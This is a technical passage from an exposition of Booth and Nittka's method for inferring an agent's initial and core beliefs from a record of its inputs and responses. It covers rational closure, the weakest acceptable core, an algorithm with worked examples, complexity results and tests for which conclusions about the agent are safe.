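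In the cake example, U₀ contains b → t and (b ∧ w) → ¬t. Together they entail ¬(b ∧ w) but not ¬b, so only b ∧ w ⇒ ¬t is p-exceptional. In the next round, U₁ contains just (b ∧ w) → ¬t. This does not rule out b ∧ w, so nothing carries over. The last round starts with nothing, and its layer is ⊤. The result is

ρ = (⊤, (b ∧ w) → ¬t, (b → t) ∧ ((b ∧ w) → ¬t))

When the agent hears b, it keeps the strongest layer and believes t. After it also hears w, that layer contradicts what the agent has kept, so the agent moves on to the next layer and believes ¬t.

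The procedure also tests the core that the observer started with. Booth and Nittka prove that if the last layer αₘ is a tautology and c is consistent, then [ρ, c] explains the record. If αₘ is not a tautology, no sequence paired with that core explains the record.

### A record with a lost belief

The next record contains a negative conditional. This time Ann is a guest at a party, and the agent is someone who hears about it afterwards. Let p be "Ann came", q "Bob came" and s "Sam came". Told that Ann came, the agent believes that Sam came. Told that Bob came too, it no longer believes this. The record is

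⟨(p, s, ∅), (q, ⊤, {s})⟩

With no core beliefs (c = ⊤), the combined inputs are p and p ∧ q. The positive conditionals are p ⇒ s and p ∧ q ⇒ ⊤, and the negative one is p ∧ q ⇒ s.

| Round | Positive conditionals | Negative conditionals | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p ⇒ s, p ∧ q ⇒ ⊤ | p ∧ q ⇒ s | (p → s) ∧ ¬(p ∧ q) |
| 1 | p ∧ q ⇒ ⊤ | p ∧ q ⇒ s | ⊤ |
| 2 | none | none | ⊤ |

In round 0, U₀ begins with p → s and the tautology (p ∧ q) → ⊤. Adding p ∧ q to these would let the agent infer s, so the negative conditional is n-exceptional and ¬(p ∧ q) goes into U₀. The set now rules out p ∧ q but not p, since Ann and Sam could have come without Bob, so only p ⇒ s drops out.

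In round 1, U₁ contains only the tautology. Adding p ∧ q to it does not yield s, so this time the negative conditional is not exceptional. The positive one isn't either, because a tautology does not rule out p ∧ q. Nothing carries over, and round 2 ends the procedure. The sequence is

ρ = (⊤, ⊤, (p → s) ∧ ¬(p ∧ q))

Its strongest layer is equivalent to p → (s ∧ ¬q), so the agent initially believed that if Ann came, Sam came and Bob did not.

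This starting state reproduces the record. On hearing p, the agent believes p ∧ s ∧ ¬q. On hearing q, it keeps q, then p, but skips the layer p → (s ∧ ¬q) because it contradicts p ∧ q. The agent therefore believes p ∧ q and has no opinion on Sam.

After hearing about Ann, the agent must have believed that Bob was absent (¬q), although nobody had mentioned him. Otherwise, the news about Bob would have been compatible with its beliefs, so by vacuity it would have added q and kept everything else, including s. But it gave up s. The only input before that news was p, which doesn't entail ¬q, so the agent must have started with p → ¬q. Rational monotonicity leads to the same result. The agent had p ⇒ s and lacked p ∧ q ⇒ s, so it must have had p ⇒ ¬q.

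This argument depends on vacuity, which some sensible people would violate. Suppose someone believes whatever she thinks is at least 80 per cent likely. On hearing that Ann came, she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Bob came too. She is sure that Sam came if Bob stayed away, and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Sam came if Bob did. Her overall probability that Sam came is then 82 per cent, so she believes it. She doesn't believe that Bob stayed away, because she gives that only 70 per cent. When she learns that Bob came, her probability for Sam falls to 40 per cent, and she stops believing that he came. She produces exactly this record without ever having believed ¬q.

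The assumed core also affects the result. If the observer instead assumes that the agent's core is p → ¬q (Ann and Bob never go to the same party), the record again has an explanation, with the same beliefs before and after the first input as in the first explanation. But on hearing that Bob came, the agent concludes that Ann did not, whereas in the first explanation it ends up believing that both came. Both explanations fit the record, so the observer cannot tell from it which is correct.

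A third entry can rule out the empty core. Suppose the agent next hears that Rita came (r), and now believes that Bob did not. Without a core, the agent would believe all three inputs, because they are consistent with one another and it considers them before anything in ρ. The new conditional is p ∧ q ∧ r ⇒ ¬q. As a material implication, it is equivalent to ¬(p ∧ q ∧ r), so it rules out its own input and carries over in every round. The last layer is ¬(p ∧ q ∧ r), which is not a tautology, so the observer has to give the agent some core belief. The layer also helps the observer find that belief.

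### Predicting the next response

Once the observer has a starting state, they can predict what the agent would believe after the next input by adding that input to the sequence and applying the same method.

Suppose the agent hears that it rained overnight (p) and believes that the match is off (q). The record is ⟨(p, q, ∅)⟩. With no core, the procedure gives ρ = (⊤, p → q), so the agent began with only the belief that the match is off if it rained. Booth and Nittka consider two ways the conversation could continue:

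| Next input | Sentences in the order the agent considers them | Sentences it skips | What it believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬(p ∧ q) | ¬(p ∧ q), p, p → q | p → q | p ∧ ¬q |
| ¬p | ¬p, p, p → q | p | ¬p |

In the first case, the agent learns that the two things it believes are not both true. It keeps its belief about the rain and gives up its belief about the match, because it has just heard about the rain and had only inferred that the match was off. In the second case, it learns that it did not rain. It still believes p → q, but that now follows trivially from ¬p, so it has no opinion about the match.

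The second prediction depends on assuming that the agent believed q only because it had heard p, which the record doesn't establish. The agent could have known from the start that the match was off, with ρ = (q), and would then still have believed it after hearing ¬p. Booth and Nittka prefer the first explanation because it attributes less to the agent.

### In what sense this starting state is best

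"Less" needs a definition because two explanations can differ at several points in the record. Booth and Nittka find the first point at which the explanations' belief traces differ, and prefer the explanation in which the agent's beliefs are logically weaker at that point. If neither belief set entails the other there, they rank neither explanation above the other.

Their first theorem is that, for any core that can explain the record, the rational closure sequence is at least as good in this comparison as any other sequence that explains the record with that core. The rational closure therefore gives the agent the weakest possible initial beliefs, since every explanation with the same core attributes at least those beliefs to the agent. In the example about the match, any explanation without core beliefs must include p → q at the start.

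The theorem gives much less assurance about later beliefs, because the comparison puts early ones first. In the party example, suppose the observer learned nothing about the agent's beliefs after the agent heard about Bob. The record is now ⟨(p, s, ∅), (q, ⊤, ∅)⟩, and the rational closure sequence is (⊤, p → s). The agent no longer needs any initial belief about Bob, but by the end it believes p ∧ q ∧ s, so the observer concludes that it still thinks Sam came. The explanation from the original record, which starts with p → (s ∧ ¬q), also fits this shorter record, and under it the agent no longer believes s at the end. The observer has attributed a stronger final belief as a result of choosing weaker initial ones. A later belief in the preferred trace may therefore be missing from other explanations, and the observer has to test it before relying on it.

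The second theorem concerns predictions. Different starting sequences can produce the same trace through the record and still lead to different beliefs after the next input. For the record ⟨(p, q, ∅)⟩, Booth and Nittka compare the sequence (p → q) with (p ∧ ¬q ∧ r, p → q). In both cases the agent first believes p → q, and then p ∧ q. Let r be "they are playing indoors", and suppose the agent now hears that it rained and the match is on (p ∧ ¬q). With the first sequence, the agent believes only that. With the second, it also believes that they are playing indoors, because the older sentence p ∧ ¬q ∧ r is now consistent with everything it has kept.

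Nothing in the record supports attributing a belief about indoor play. Booth and Nittka therefore prefer the sequence that leads to weaker beliefs after every possible next input. They prove that the rational closure sequence does best on this comparison among the sequences that do best on the first. Because a series of inputs reduces to a single input, the result holds for any number of further inputs. Other sequences may do equally well, but they all give the same belief trace.

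### Minimising change instead of belief

An observer could instead try to minimise change. According to the survey *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024), reasoning about change very often means assuming as little change as possible. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang (2002), in *Belief Extrapolation (or how to Reason About Observations and Unpredicted Change)*, apply this idea to a series of reports about a world that may be changing.

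They start from a scenario ⟨θ₁, …, θₙ⟩, where θᵢ is known to be true at time i. They consider every history of the world that fits the scenario and prefer those with the least change. They offer several ways to measure change, such as counting every change, penalizing some changes more than others, or preferring changes that happen as late as possible. One should believe about a given time whatever is true at that time in all the preferred histories. In *Reasoning about unpredicted change and explicit time* (2024), they call a change in the truth value of a single fact a *surprise*, and explain reports made at different times by the surprises that must have occurred between them.

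The scenario ⟨p, q, r⟩ shows the difference. Suppose somebody finds a window open on Monday, a lamp lit on Tuesday and a door locked on Wednesday. All three facts could have been true throughout, so by extrapolation we conclude that they were. Suppose instead that an agent with no core beliefs hears the same three sentences, one a day, and accepts each. The record is ⟨(p, p, ∅), (q, q, ∅), (r, r, ∅)⟩, and every positive conditional becomes a tautology, so the agent needs no initial beliefs.

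| Time | What extrapolation gives as true | What the rational closure gives as believed |
|---|---|---|
| before the first report | no entry in the scenario | ⊤ |
| Monday | p ∧ q ∧ r | p |
| Tuesday | p ∧ q ∧ r | p ∧ q |
| Wednesday | p ∧ q ∧ r | p ∧ q ∧ r |

Booth and Nittka call extrapolation credulous and their own approach sceptical. The lamp may well have been on since Monday, but that is no reason to think the agent believed it was on before anyone told it, and the agent might even have believed it was off. In their setting, the world stays the same, but the agent may have poor information about it and change its mind often and drastically.

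The observer can make the two methods agree by recording ⊤ as every input, which gives ⟨(⊤, p, ∅), (⊤, q, ∅), (⊤, r, ∅)⟩. A tautology gives the agent no information, so its beliefs cannot have changed and it must have believed p ∧ q ∧ r from the start. This works only if the reports are consistent with each other. If they conflict, the record has no explanation, whereas extrapolation attributes the conflict to a change in the world.

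The same contrast appears when an input has content but cannot account for the change. Extrapolation can handle the scenario ⟨p ∧ ¬q, p ∧ q⟩, in which q became true between the two reports. But no [ρ, c] agent produces the record ⟨(p, p ∧ ¬q, ∅), (p, p ∧ q, ∅)⟩, because hearing p a second time in a row gives the agent no reason to change its mind about q. Extrapolation allows changes that nobody reported, while Booth and Nittka require the recorded inputs to account for every change of belief.

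An observer who knows that an agent rarely changes its mind might want an explanation with the fewest changes of belief, even if that means attributing more beliefs at the start. Booth and Nittka leave open whether one can construct explanations that minimise something other than belief.

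## Finding the beliefs the agent will not give up

The rational closure gives the observer the best starting sequence for a core they have already assumed. But the observer doesn't usually know the core, and a wrong one may not fit the agent's recorded responses. In the party example, the agent's response to the news about Rita ruled out the empty core, so the observer has to find a better one using the same record.

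### How responses reveal a core

In the record ⟨(p, ¬p, ∅)⟩, the agent rejects p, so under the [ρ, c] model its core must entail ¬p. The record does not require a stronger core, and Booth and Nittka explain it with the core ¬p and a starting sequence that adds nothing.

The core can also make the agent give up an input it accepted earlier. Suppose the agent hears that Bob will be in Paris on Monday (p) and believes it. It then hears that Bob will be in Rome on Monday (q) and concludes that he won't be in Paris. The record is ⟨(p, p, ∅), (q, ¬p, ∅)⟩. By recalcitrance, the core must entail q → ¬p, which means that Bob will not be in both cities. It needs nothing else. With this core, the agent believes p ∧ ¬q after the first input and q ∧ ¬p after the second.

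Most people would not hold that belief about Bob firmly. If they heard that he was flying from Paris to Rome at noon, they would accept that he would be in both cities. An agent with the core q → ¬p would reject p ∧ q no matter how often it was told. The model makes the belief impossible to give up because the agent considers its two newest inputs before anything in ρ, so only a core belief can make it choose between them. A core may therefore contain both real convictions and ordinary background knowledge that outweighed something the agent had just heard.

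### Why the observer chooses the weakest core

A record that has an explanation usually has several acceptable cores. When Ann rejects the claim about Manchester, her core may be that the Beatles came from Liverpool and not Manchester, or that they came from London and not Manchester. The observer doesn't have to pick one, because Booth and Nittka prove that if c₁ and c₂ are both acceptable, so is c₁ ∨ c₂.

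The proof takes two agents that fit the record, one with core c₁ and one with core c₂, and combines them into a third. The combined agent has the core c₁ ∨ c₂, and the newest sentence in its starting sequence is c₁. The first agent's sentences come next, with each sentence β rewritten as c₁ → β, and then the second agent's, with each β rewritten as ¬c₁ → β.

To work out its beliefs, the combined agent considers its core and inputs, and then c₁. If c₁ is consistent with what it has kept, it keeps c₁ and has the first agent's beliefs. If not, it already believes ¬c₁, and therefore c₂, so it has the second agent's beliefs. Either way, its beliefs fit the record after every input.

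A language with finitely many letters has only finitely many sentences that differ in meaning, so the observer can combine all the acceptable cores into one disjunction. That disjunction is also acceptable, and every acceptable core entails it, so it is the unique weakest acceptable core. In Ann's case it is ¬m. Booth and Nittka pair the weakest core with its rational closure sequence and call the result the *rational explanation* of the record.

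Nittka and Booth justify choosing the weakest core by what it lets the observer predict. If the weakest core entails ¬φ, every acceptable core does, including the agent's real one. The agent will therefore reject φ, provided it follows the model and the record is correct. A stronger core doesn't offer this guarantee. An observer who gave Ann the Liverpool core would predict that she would reject the claim that the Beatles did not come from Liverpool, but she might accept it. Even the weakest core doesn't guarantee predicted acceptances, because the agent's real core may be stronger.

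Choosing the weakest core never forces the observer to attribute more initial beliefs to the agent to make up for what the core lacks. Before the first input, the combined agent in the proof keeps c₁ and so has the first agent's beliefs. The observer can therefore turn any explanation into one with the weakest core and the same initial beliefs. The rational closure sequence gives the weakest initial beliefs possible with that core, so every explanation, whatever its core, includes at least the initial beliefs of the rational explanation.

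### How more evidence affects the core

Booth and Nittka also ask what to expect of any method that takes a record and returns a core. They consider four conditions:

- *Acceptability*: if the record has an acceptable core, the method returns one.
- *Consistency*: if the method returns a consistent sentence, the record has an acceptable core.
- *Right monotony*: if the observer adds entries to the end of the record, the new core entails the old one.
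- *Left monotony*: if the observer adds entries to the beginning, the new core entails the old one.

Choosing the weakest core meets all four conditions, if the method returns ⊥ when no core is acceptable. The monotony conditions hold because any core that explains a longer record also explains the shorter one. If the extra entries come at the end, the same starting state explains both records. If they come at the beginning, the agent's state after those entries explains the rest with the same core.

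The party example illustrates both conditions. The first two entries need no core, but the news about Rita makes one necessary. Suppose a second observer arrives just in time for that news and sees only that the agent hears r and believes ¬q. This observer's record, ⟨(r, ¬q, ∅)⟩, needs no core either, since the agent may have started with an ordinary belief in r → ¬q. If the observer then learns that the agent had heard q immediately before r, they have to move r → ¬q into the core, because the agent would have given up an ordinary older belief in favor of the two inputs.

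Learning more about what the agent did or didn't believe after an input also can't weaken the core, but discovering a missed input in the middle of the record can.

Any method that meets the first two conditions and either monotony condition must return the weakest core. Suppose a method returned, for some record, an acceptable core ψ stronger than the weakest one. An agent with the weakest core could next hear ¬ψ and accept it, so the record would still have an explanation after the observer added (¬ψ, ¬ψ, ∅) to the end. By acceptability, the method would have to return an acceptable core for this longer record, and by right monotony that core would entail ψ. But an agent whose core entails ψ rejects ¬ψ, so the core could not explain the new entry.

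Booth and Nittka give a similar proof for left monotony. They find it surprising that, given the first two conditions, each monotony condition implies the other.

### The algorithm

An observer could find the weakest core by testing every sentence in the language, but this would be impractical for all but the smallest languages. Booth and Nittka instead start with no core and use each failed attempt to improve it:

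1. Set the core c to ⊤.
2. Calculate the rational closure sequence ρ = (αₘ, …, α₀) for the record and this core.
3. If αₘ is not a tautology, replace c with c ∧ αₘ and go back to step 2.
4. If αₘ is a tautology, stop. If c is consistent, [ρ, c] is the rational explanation. If c is a contradiction, the record has no explanation.

The last layer, αₘ, is the weakest sentence in the sequence. When it is not a tautology, some conditionals have remained exceptional to the end, so no sequence can produce the right responses to their inputs. Booth and Nittka show that αₘ is then equivalent to the claim that all those combined inputs are false. Adding αₘ to the core stops the agent from arriving at them.

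The first acceptable core that the algorithm reaches is the weakest one. Every acceptable core entails ⊤, the first candidate. Booth and Nittka prove that any acceptable core that entails the current candidate also entails αₘ, so it entails the next candidate too. The algorithm always stops, because each correction makes the core strictly stronger and the language is finite. At worst, c becomes a contradiction and the sequence is just (⊤).

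### Three passes through one record

The full party record is

⟨(p, s, ∅), (q, ⊤, {s}), (r, ¬q, ∅)⟩

As before, p, q, r and s mean that Ann, Bob, Rita and Sam came, in that order. The algorithm needs three passes, and the third entry causes both corrections:

| Pass | Core | Combined input after the news about Rita | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊤ | p ∧ q ∧ r | ¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ ¬r |
| 2 | ¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ ¬r | ¬p ∧ q ∧ r | p ∨ ¬q ∨ ¬r |
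| 3 | ¬q ∨ ¬r | p ∧ ¬q ∧ r | ⊤ |

In the first pass, the agent has no core and believes all three inputs, so it can't believe ¬q. The algorithm adds the belief that Ann, Bob and Rita did not all come.

In the second pass, the agent keeps the news about Rita, then the news about Bob, and gives up the news about Ann because it is the oldest. It still believes that Bob came, so this core fails too. The new last layer rules out that Bob and Rita came without Ann. The old core already ruled out that they came with her, so together they amount to ¬q ∨ ¬r, which means that Bob and Rita did not both come.

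In the third pass, the agent keeps the news about Rita, concludes that Bob did not come, and still believes that Ann did. The last layer is a tautology, so the algorithm stops. The sequence is

ρ = (⊤, ⊤, (p ∧ (¬q ∨ ¬r) → s) ∧ ¬(p ∧ q ∧ ¬r))

Given the core, the strongest layer amounts to p → (s ∧ ¬q), the same initial belief that the agent needed for the first two entries alone. The belief trace is:

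| Time | Beliefs | In words |
|---|---|---|
| before the first input | (¬q ∨ ¬r) ∧ (p → (s ∧ ¬q)) | Bob and Rita did not both come; if Ann came, Sam came and Bob did not |
| after p | p ∧ ¬q ∧ s | Ann and Sam came, Bob did not |
| after q | p ∧ q ∧ ¬r | Ann and Bob came, Rita did not |
| after r | p ∧ ¬q ∧ r ∧ s | Ann, Rita and Sam came, Bob did not |

None of the three entries directly shows whether the agent accepted its input, but under this explanation it accepted all three inputs. The observer can be sure that it accepted q and r, because its beliefs changed after both and a rejected input changes nothing. The observer can't be sure about p, because if the agent's core also contained ¬p, it could have rejected the news about Ann and believed from the start that Sam came.

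At the end, the agent again believes that Sam came, although nobody has mentioned him. Booth and Nittka explain that its apparent reason for doubting this was the news about Bob, which it no longer believes. That is plausible, but the record is also consistent with a different outcome. Suppose the agent has the same core but starts with the belief that if Ann came, Sam came and neither Bob nor Rita did. The news about Rita then contradicts that belief, just as the news about Bob did, and the agent ends up with no opinion on Sam.

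In this example, the observer can use recalcitrance to find the core in one step. The agent heard q, then r, and then believed ¬q, so its core must entail r → ¬q. The algorithm takes longer, but it also works when the observer can't find the core by comparing two neighbouring entries.

### Records that no core explains

For some records, the algorithm keeps strengthening the core until it becomes a contradiction. One such record is ⟨(p, ⊤, {p, ¬p})⟩, which describes an agent that responds to p with a sincere "really?". In the first pass, an agent without a core would believe p, which contradicts the entry, so the algorithm adds ¬p to the core. In the second pass, the agent rejects p and believes ¬p, which also contradicts the entry, so the algorithm adds p, making the core ¬p ∧ p.

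The record ⟨(p, ¬p, ∅), (¬p, p, ∅)⟩ describes an agent that denies each input it receives. Its core must entail ¬p for it to reject the first input and p for it to reject the second. The algorithm reaches a contradiction after one pass, because it turns the conditionals p ⇒ ¬p and ¬p ⇒ p into material implications, which are equivalent to ¬p and p.

An observer could take a long time to recognise a person who simply enjoys contradicting people, because the algorithm fails only once he has denied sentences that can't all be false together. Until then, it adds the negation of each sentence he denies to his core, and by right monotony his later denials never remove anything from that core.

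In 2005, Booth and Nittka allowed the core to be a contradiction, so every record had an explanation. They called an explanation with a contradictory core "most unsatisfactory", because it has the agent believe everything at every step. In 2008 they changed the definition because they thought it better to admit that they had no explanation than to claim that the agent was inconsistent. By then, their records could also include sentences marked as not believed, and an agent that believes everything can't fit such a record.

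When the algorithm finds no explanation, at least one of the observer's assumptions must be wrong, but the result doesn't identify which one. Suppose the agent that heard about Bob's Monday now learns that he is flying from Paris to Rome, and accepts that he will be in both cities. The record becomes

⟨(p, p, ∅), (q, ¬p, ∅), (p ∧ q, p ∧ q, ∅)⟩

The first two entries require the core q → ¬p, which contradicts the third input, so no core explains all three. The agent has responded sensibly throughout. The observer may be wrong to assume that the agent's core never changes, or may have missed an input.

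### The cost of finding the core

Each pass requires at most a polynomial number of satisfiability tests, which check whether some assignment of truth values makes a sentence true. The number of passes can be much larger. Booth and Nittka give a record that forces the algorithm through exponentially many cores:

⟨(p₁, ⊤, ∅), …, (pₙ, ⊤, ∅), (pₙ₊₁, ¬p₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬pₙ₊₁, ∅)⟩

For example, someone might name ten cities to Ann, one after another, as the home of the Beatles. She reveals nothing about what she believes until the last one, when she says the band came from none of the ten. The logic allows a band to have ten homes, so without a core she would believe all ten claims. The first correction rules out only believing all ten together. In the next pass she gives up the oldest claim and believes the other nine, and the algorithm rules out that combination too.

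It continues like a binary counter counting down until one combination is left, in which all ten claims are false. This takes 1,023 corrections, and each additional city roughly doubles the number, so twenty cities would require more than a million.

The observer can find this core much faster by reasoning backwards. Ann rejected the tenth claim, so her core rules it out. The ninth is the next one she considers, and she doesn't believe it either, so her core must also rule it out. The same reasoning applies to the other eight.

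The algorithm can therefore be slow even when the answer is easy to find. Booth and Nittka accordingly suggest that it may be the wrong basis for measuring how hard the problem is in general. They classify the underlying questions separately:

| Question | Complexity class | Is it complete for the class? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a given state [ρ, c] explain the record? | Δ₂ᴾ | yes |
| Is a given core acceptable? | Δ₂ᴾ | yes |
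| Does the record have any explanation? | Σ₂ᴾ | open in 2008 |
| Is a given core the weakest acceptable one? | Π₂ᴾ | open in 2008 |

These classes extend NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Satisfiability is the standard example. A problem is in Δ₂ᴾ if a computer could solve it in polynomial time with an oracle that instantly answers questions in NP. The first two questions are complete for this class, meaning they are as hard as any problem in it. The computer scientist Bernhard Nebel had already proved that a problem about a similar revision rule is complete, and Booth and Nittka show that the two questions are too by reducing his problem to each of them.

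For a problem in Σ₂ᴾ, the computer can confirm a "yes" by making a guess and checking it with the oracle. For example, it can confirm that a record has an explanation by guessing a core and checking that the core is acceptable. For a problem in Π₂ᴾ, it can confirm a "no" the same way. It can show that an acceptable core is not the weakest by guessing another acceptable core that doesn't entail the first.

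An observer with a guess about the agent's core can test it by calculating the rational closure once. If the core passes, the observer has an explanation of the record, but a weaker core might also explain it.

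## Testing which conclusions about the agent are safe

The rational explanation is only one of the starting states that fit a record, and the agent may have started in another. The observer can therefore reach false conclusions even if the agent follows the [ρ, c] model and the record is correct. Nittka and Booth show this with several short records.

### How the best explanation can be wrong

Suppose the observer asks Ann when a meeting is, and she says Monday (p). The question gives her no information, so the input is ⊤. A colleague then tells her that the meeting isn't on Monday (¬p), and her reply reveals nothing. Finally, the colleague tells her that it is on Monday or Tuesday, but not both. If r stands for "the meeting is on Tuesday", this input is r ↔ ¬p. Ann replies that it must be one of those two days, then. The record is

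⟨(⊤, p, ∅), (¬p, ⊤, ∅), (r ↔ ¬p, r ∨ p, ∅)⟩

The rational explanation gives Ann an ordinary belief in p and no core. But the record also fits an agent whose core is p.

| Time | Beliefs under the rational explanation | Beliefs if her core is p |
|---|---|---|
| before the first input | p | p |
| after ⊤ | p | p |
| after ¬p | ¬p | p |
| after r ↔ ¬p | r ∧ ¬p | p ∧ ¬r |

The observer concludes that Ann accepted the correction and now expects the meeting on Tuesday. But if her core is p, she will turn up on Monday.

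Assuming the wrong core can also mislead the observer about an agent that accepts every input. Suppose an agent hears and accepts that Bob will be in Paris on Monday (p), then that he will be in Rome that day (q). It then hears that Rita will be in Paris if and only if Bob is (r ↔ p), and its reply reveals nothing about its beliefs. The record is ⟨(p, p, ∅), (q, q, ∅), (r ↔ p, ⊤, ∅)⟩. The rational explanation has no core, so the observer concludes that the agent expects Bob in both cities and Rita in Paris. But if the agent's core is q → ¬p, it stopped believing that Bob would be in Paris when it heard about Rome, and it now believes that neither Bob nor Rita will be in Paris.

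Even the right core isn't enough. Suppose an agent hears that it rained overnight (p) and believes that the match is off (q). It then hears that the ground staff had covered the pitch (r), and says nothing about the match. The record is

⟨(p, q, ∅), (r, ⊤, ∅)⟩

Under the rational explanation, [(p → q), ⊤], the agent ends up believing p ∧ q ∧ r, so the observer concludes that it still thinks the match is off. Suppose the agent really has no core beliefs, but started in the state [(¬q, ¬r ∧ q), ⊤]. It had once heard that the match was on, and later that the pitch was uncovered and the match was off. After hearing about the rain, it still believes the match is off. When it hears that the pitch was covered, it skips ¬r ∧ q and goes back to the older sentence ¬q, which is consistent with everything it has kept, so it now believes the match is on.

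The theorem about the rational closure sequence guarantees a later belief only if the predicted and actual belief sets have matched at every earlier point. In this example they differ before the first input, when the observer attributes p → q to the agent but the agent believes ¬r ∧ q.

### Safe conclusions and how to test them

Nittka and Booth call a conclusion *safe* if it holds in every explanation of the record. It is safe to conclude that the agent believed ψ after input i if it believes ψ at that point in every explanation, and that it did not believe ψ if it believes ψ at that point in no explanation. If the model and the record are right, the agent's real starting state is one of the explanations, so a safe conclusion cannot be wrong. The agent's belief may still be false, since the agent may have accepted bad information.

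If a record has one explanation, it has infinitely many, so the observer can't check them one by one. In Nittka and Booth's method, *hypothetical reasoning*, the observer instead looks for a counterexample by changing the record to contradict the conclusion and rerunning the algorithm that finds the rational explanation.

| Conclusion to test | Change to the record |
|---|---|
| The agent believed ψ after input i | add ψ to Dᵢ |
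| The agent did not believe ψ after input i | replace θᵢ with θᵢ ∧ ψ |
| The agent accepted input i | add φᵢ to Dᵢ |
| The agent believed ψ before the first input | put (⊤, ⊤, {ψ}) at the front |
| The agent did not believe ψ before the first input | put (⊤, ψ, ∅) at the front |

The conclusion is safe if the changed record has no explanation. Because the change only adds a condition, any explanation of the changed record also explains the original, and the conclusion is false in that explanation. Conversely, any explanation of the original in which the conclusion is false also explains the changed record. The algorithm finds an explanation whenever there is one, so rerunning it once on the changed record shows whether the conclusion is safe. The last two tests work because hearing a tautology does not change the agent's beliefs.

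The observer should first check that the original record has an explanation. If it has none, every conclusion passes the test, including contradictory ones.

### An unsafe conclusion and a safe one

The observer concluded that Ann accepted the news that the meeting was not on Monday. To test this, they add ¬p to the second entry as something she did not believe:

⟨(⊤, p, ∅), (¬p, ⊤, {¬p}), (r ↔ ¬p, r ∨ p, ∅)⟩

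In the first pass the core is ⊤, and the combined inputs are ⊤, ¬p and r ∧ ¬p. The change adds the negative conditional ¬p ⇒ ¬p, which means the agent must not believe ¬p on hearing ¬p. An agent without a core can't meet this requirement. The conditional is n-exceptional in every round, because adding ¬p to any set of sentences makes ¬p follow. The procedure adds p to the layer each time, so the last layer is p and the algorithm makes p the core.

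In the second pass, the combined inputs are p, p and p ∧ ¬r. All the positive conditionals become tautologies, and the negative one is now p ⇒ ¬p, which is not exceptional because p does not entail ¬p. The last layer is a tautology, so the algorithm stops with the core p. The changed record therefore has an explanation, so the conclusion that Ann accepted the news is unsafe. This explanation is the rival account, in which she remains convinced that the meeting is on Monday.

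For a safe conclusion, take the shorter record about Bob's Monday, ⟨(p, p, ∅), (q, ¬p, ∅)⟩, in which the agent hears about Rome and concludes that Bob won't be in Paris. Under the rational explanation, the agent already believed after the first input that Bob would not be in Rome (¬q), although nobody had mentioned Rome. To test this, the observer adds ¬q to D₁:

⟨(p, p, {¬q}), (q, ¬p, ∅)⟩

| Pass | Core | Combined inputs | Last layer |
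|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊤ | p, then p ∧ q | ¬p |
| 2 | ¬p | ¬p, then ¬p ∧ q | p |
| 3 | ⊥ | ⊥, then ⊥ | ⊤ |

In the first pass, the conditional p ∧ q ⇒ ¬p becomes a material implication equivalent to ¬(p ∧ q). Adding p to that formula would let the agent infer ¬q, which it must not believe, so the procedure adds ¬p to the layer. The layer now rules out both combined inputs. Everything carries over, and ¬p goes into the core.

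In the second pass, the agent rejects the news about Paris, but according to the first entry it believed that news. This gives the conditional ¬p ⇒ p, which as a material implication is equivalent to p, so the algorithm adds p to the core and reaches a contradiction. The changed record therefore has no explanation, so the conclusion is safe.

The observer could have reached the same result by a vacuity argument, as in the party example, but the test works even when the observer hasn't spotted such an argument.

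The observer can also add several sentences to D at once. When Ann responded to the claim about Manchester by saying that the Beatles were a wonderful band, the entry was (m, b, ∅). It isn't safe to conclude that she believed m, or that she believed ¬m. But if the observer adds both m and ¬m to D, no explanation remains, so it is safe to conclude that she believed one or the other.

That conclusion comes entirely from the model, in which an agent can't suspend judgement about an input it has heard. A real person in Ann's position might well have had no opinion. Booth and Nittka (2005), in *Beyond the Rational Explanation*, found the model only partially satisfactory for records that include what the agent did not believe. A conclusion that is safe in their sense can still be false of an agent that revises its beliefs differently from the model.

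### How much an observer can safely conclude

The initial beliefs of the rational explanation need no test, because every explanation includes them.

The observer can find every belief that is safe after a later input without testing every sentence. It is enough to test whether the agent must have ruled out each complete combination of facts. With four letters, as in the party example, this takes sixteen tests.

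For Ann's meeting there are only four combinations. After the last input, she may expect the meeting just on Tuesday or, if her core is p, just on Monday. If her core is p ∧ r, she rejects the colleague's last statement too and expects a meeting on both days. These three explanations share only the belief r ∨ p, which Ann stated, so the observer can't safely attribute any other belief about the meeting to her at that point.

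Nittka and Booth acknowledge that predictions from the rational explanation are "almost never" safe. They attribute this to the problem itself, since other explanations would remain possible whichever method was used to choose one.

An unsafe conclusion may still be a good guess, because the test gives every explanation the same weight, however strange the agent it describes. In the example about the match, the rival explanation works only if the agent has a discarded belief that happens to return at the right moment. When a conclusion fails the test, the algorithm produces a rival explanation, and the observer can judge whether it is believable. In Ann's case it is believable, and the observer can find out whether it is true by asking her again what day the meeting is.

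An agent can use the same reasoning to protect its secrets. Nittka and Booth suggest that it keep a record of its own inputs and responses, so that it can work out what others could conclude about it. If a secret is a safe conclusion from that record, an observer who has the record and knows the agent's revision rule can discover it. Even if the secret isn't a safe conclusion, the observer's best guess may still reveal it.

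### Why predicted rejections are safer than predicted acceptances

The observer can safely predict rejections from the weakest acceptable core, but not acceptances, because the agent's real core may be stronger. To test whether the agent must accept φ, the observer adds the entry (φ, ⊤, {φ}) to the end of the record. If the new record has an explanation, the agent might reject φ.

Some predictions that the agent will accept a sentence are safe. The agent always believes its core, and its beliefs are consistent, so any sentence the observer has seen it believe must be consistent with the core. The agent will therefore accept that sentence if it hears it again, and will accept anything that follows from it.

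The observer can also use evidence that the agent did not believe something. If the agent did not believe δ at some point, δ can't follow from its core, so the agent will accept ¬δ. In the party example, when the agent heard about Bob, it stopped believing that Sam came, so the observer can safely predict that it would accept the news that Sam did not come.

The same reasoning can show that the agent accepted an earlier input. If the observer asks Ann again and she says that the meeting isn't on Monday, p can't be in her core. So she must have accepted the colleague's correction when she first heard it.

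Most other predictions of acceptance fail because the record doesn't cover the relevant part of the core. An agent that has accepted ten statements about football may have a core belief about politics that none of them contradicted.

### What further evidence would narrow the field

The computer scientist Sébastien Konieczny suggested to Nittka and Booth that the observer assume the last recorded belief, θₙ, is everything the agent believes at that point. The agent believes its core, so θₙ must entail that core, which must itself entail the weakest acceptable core. If Ann rejects the claim about Manchester and the observer knows that ¬m is all she believes, her core must be exactly ¬m.

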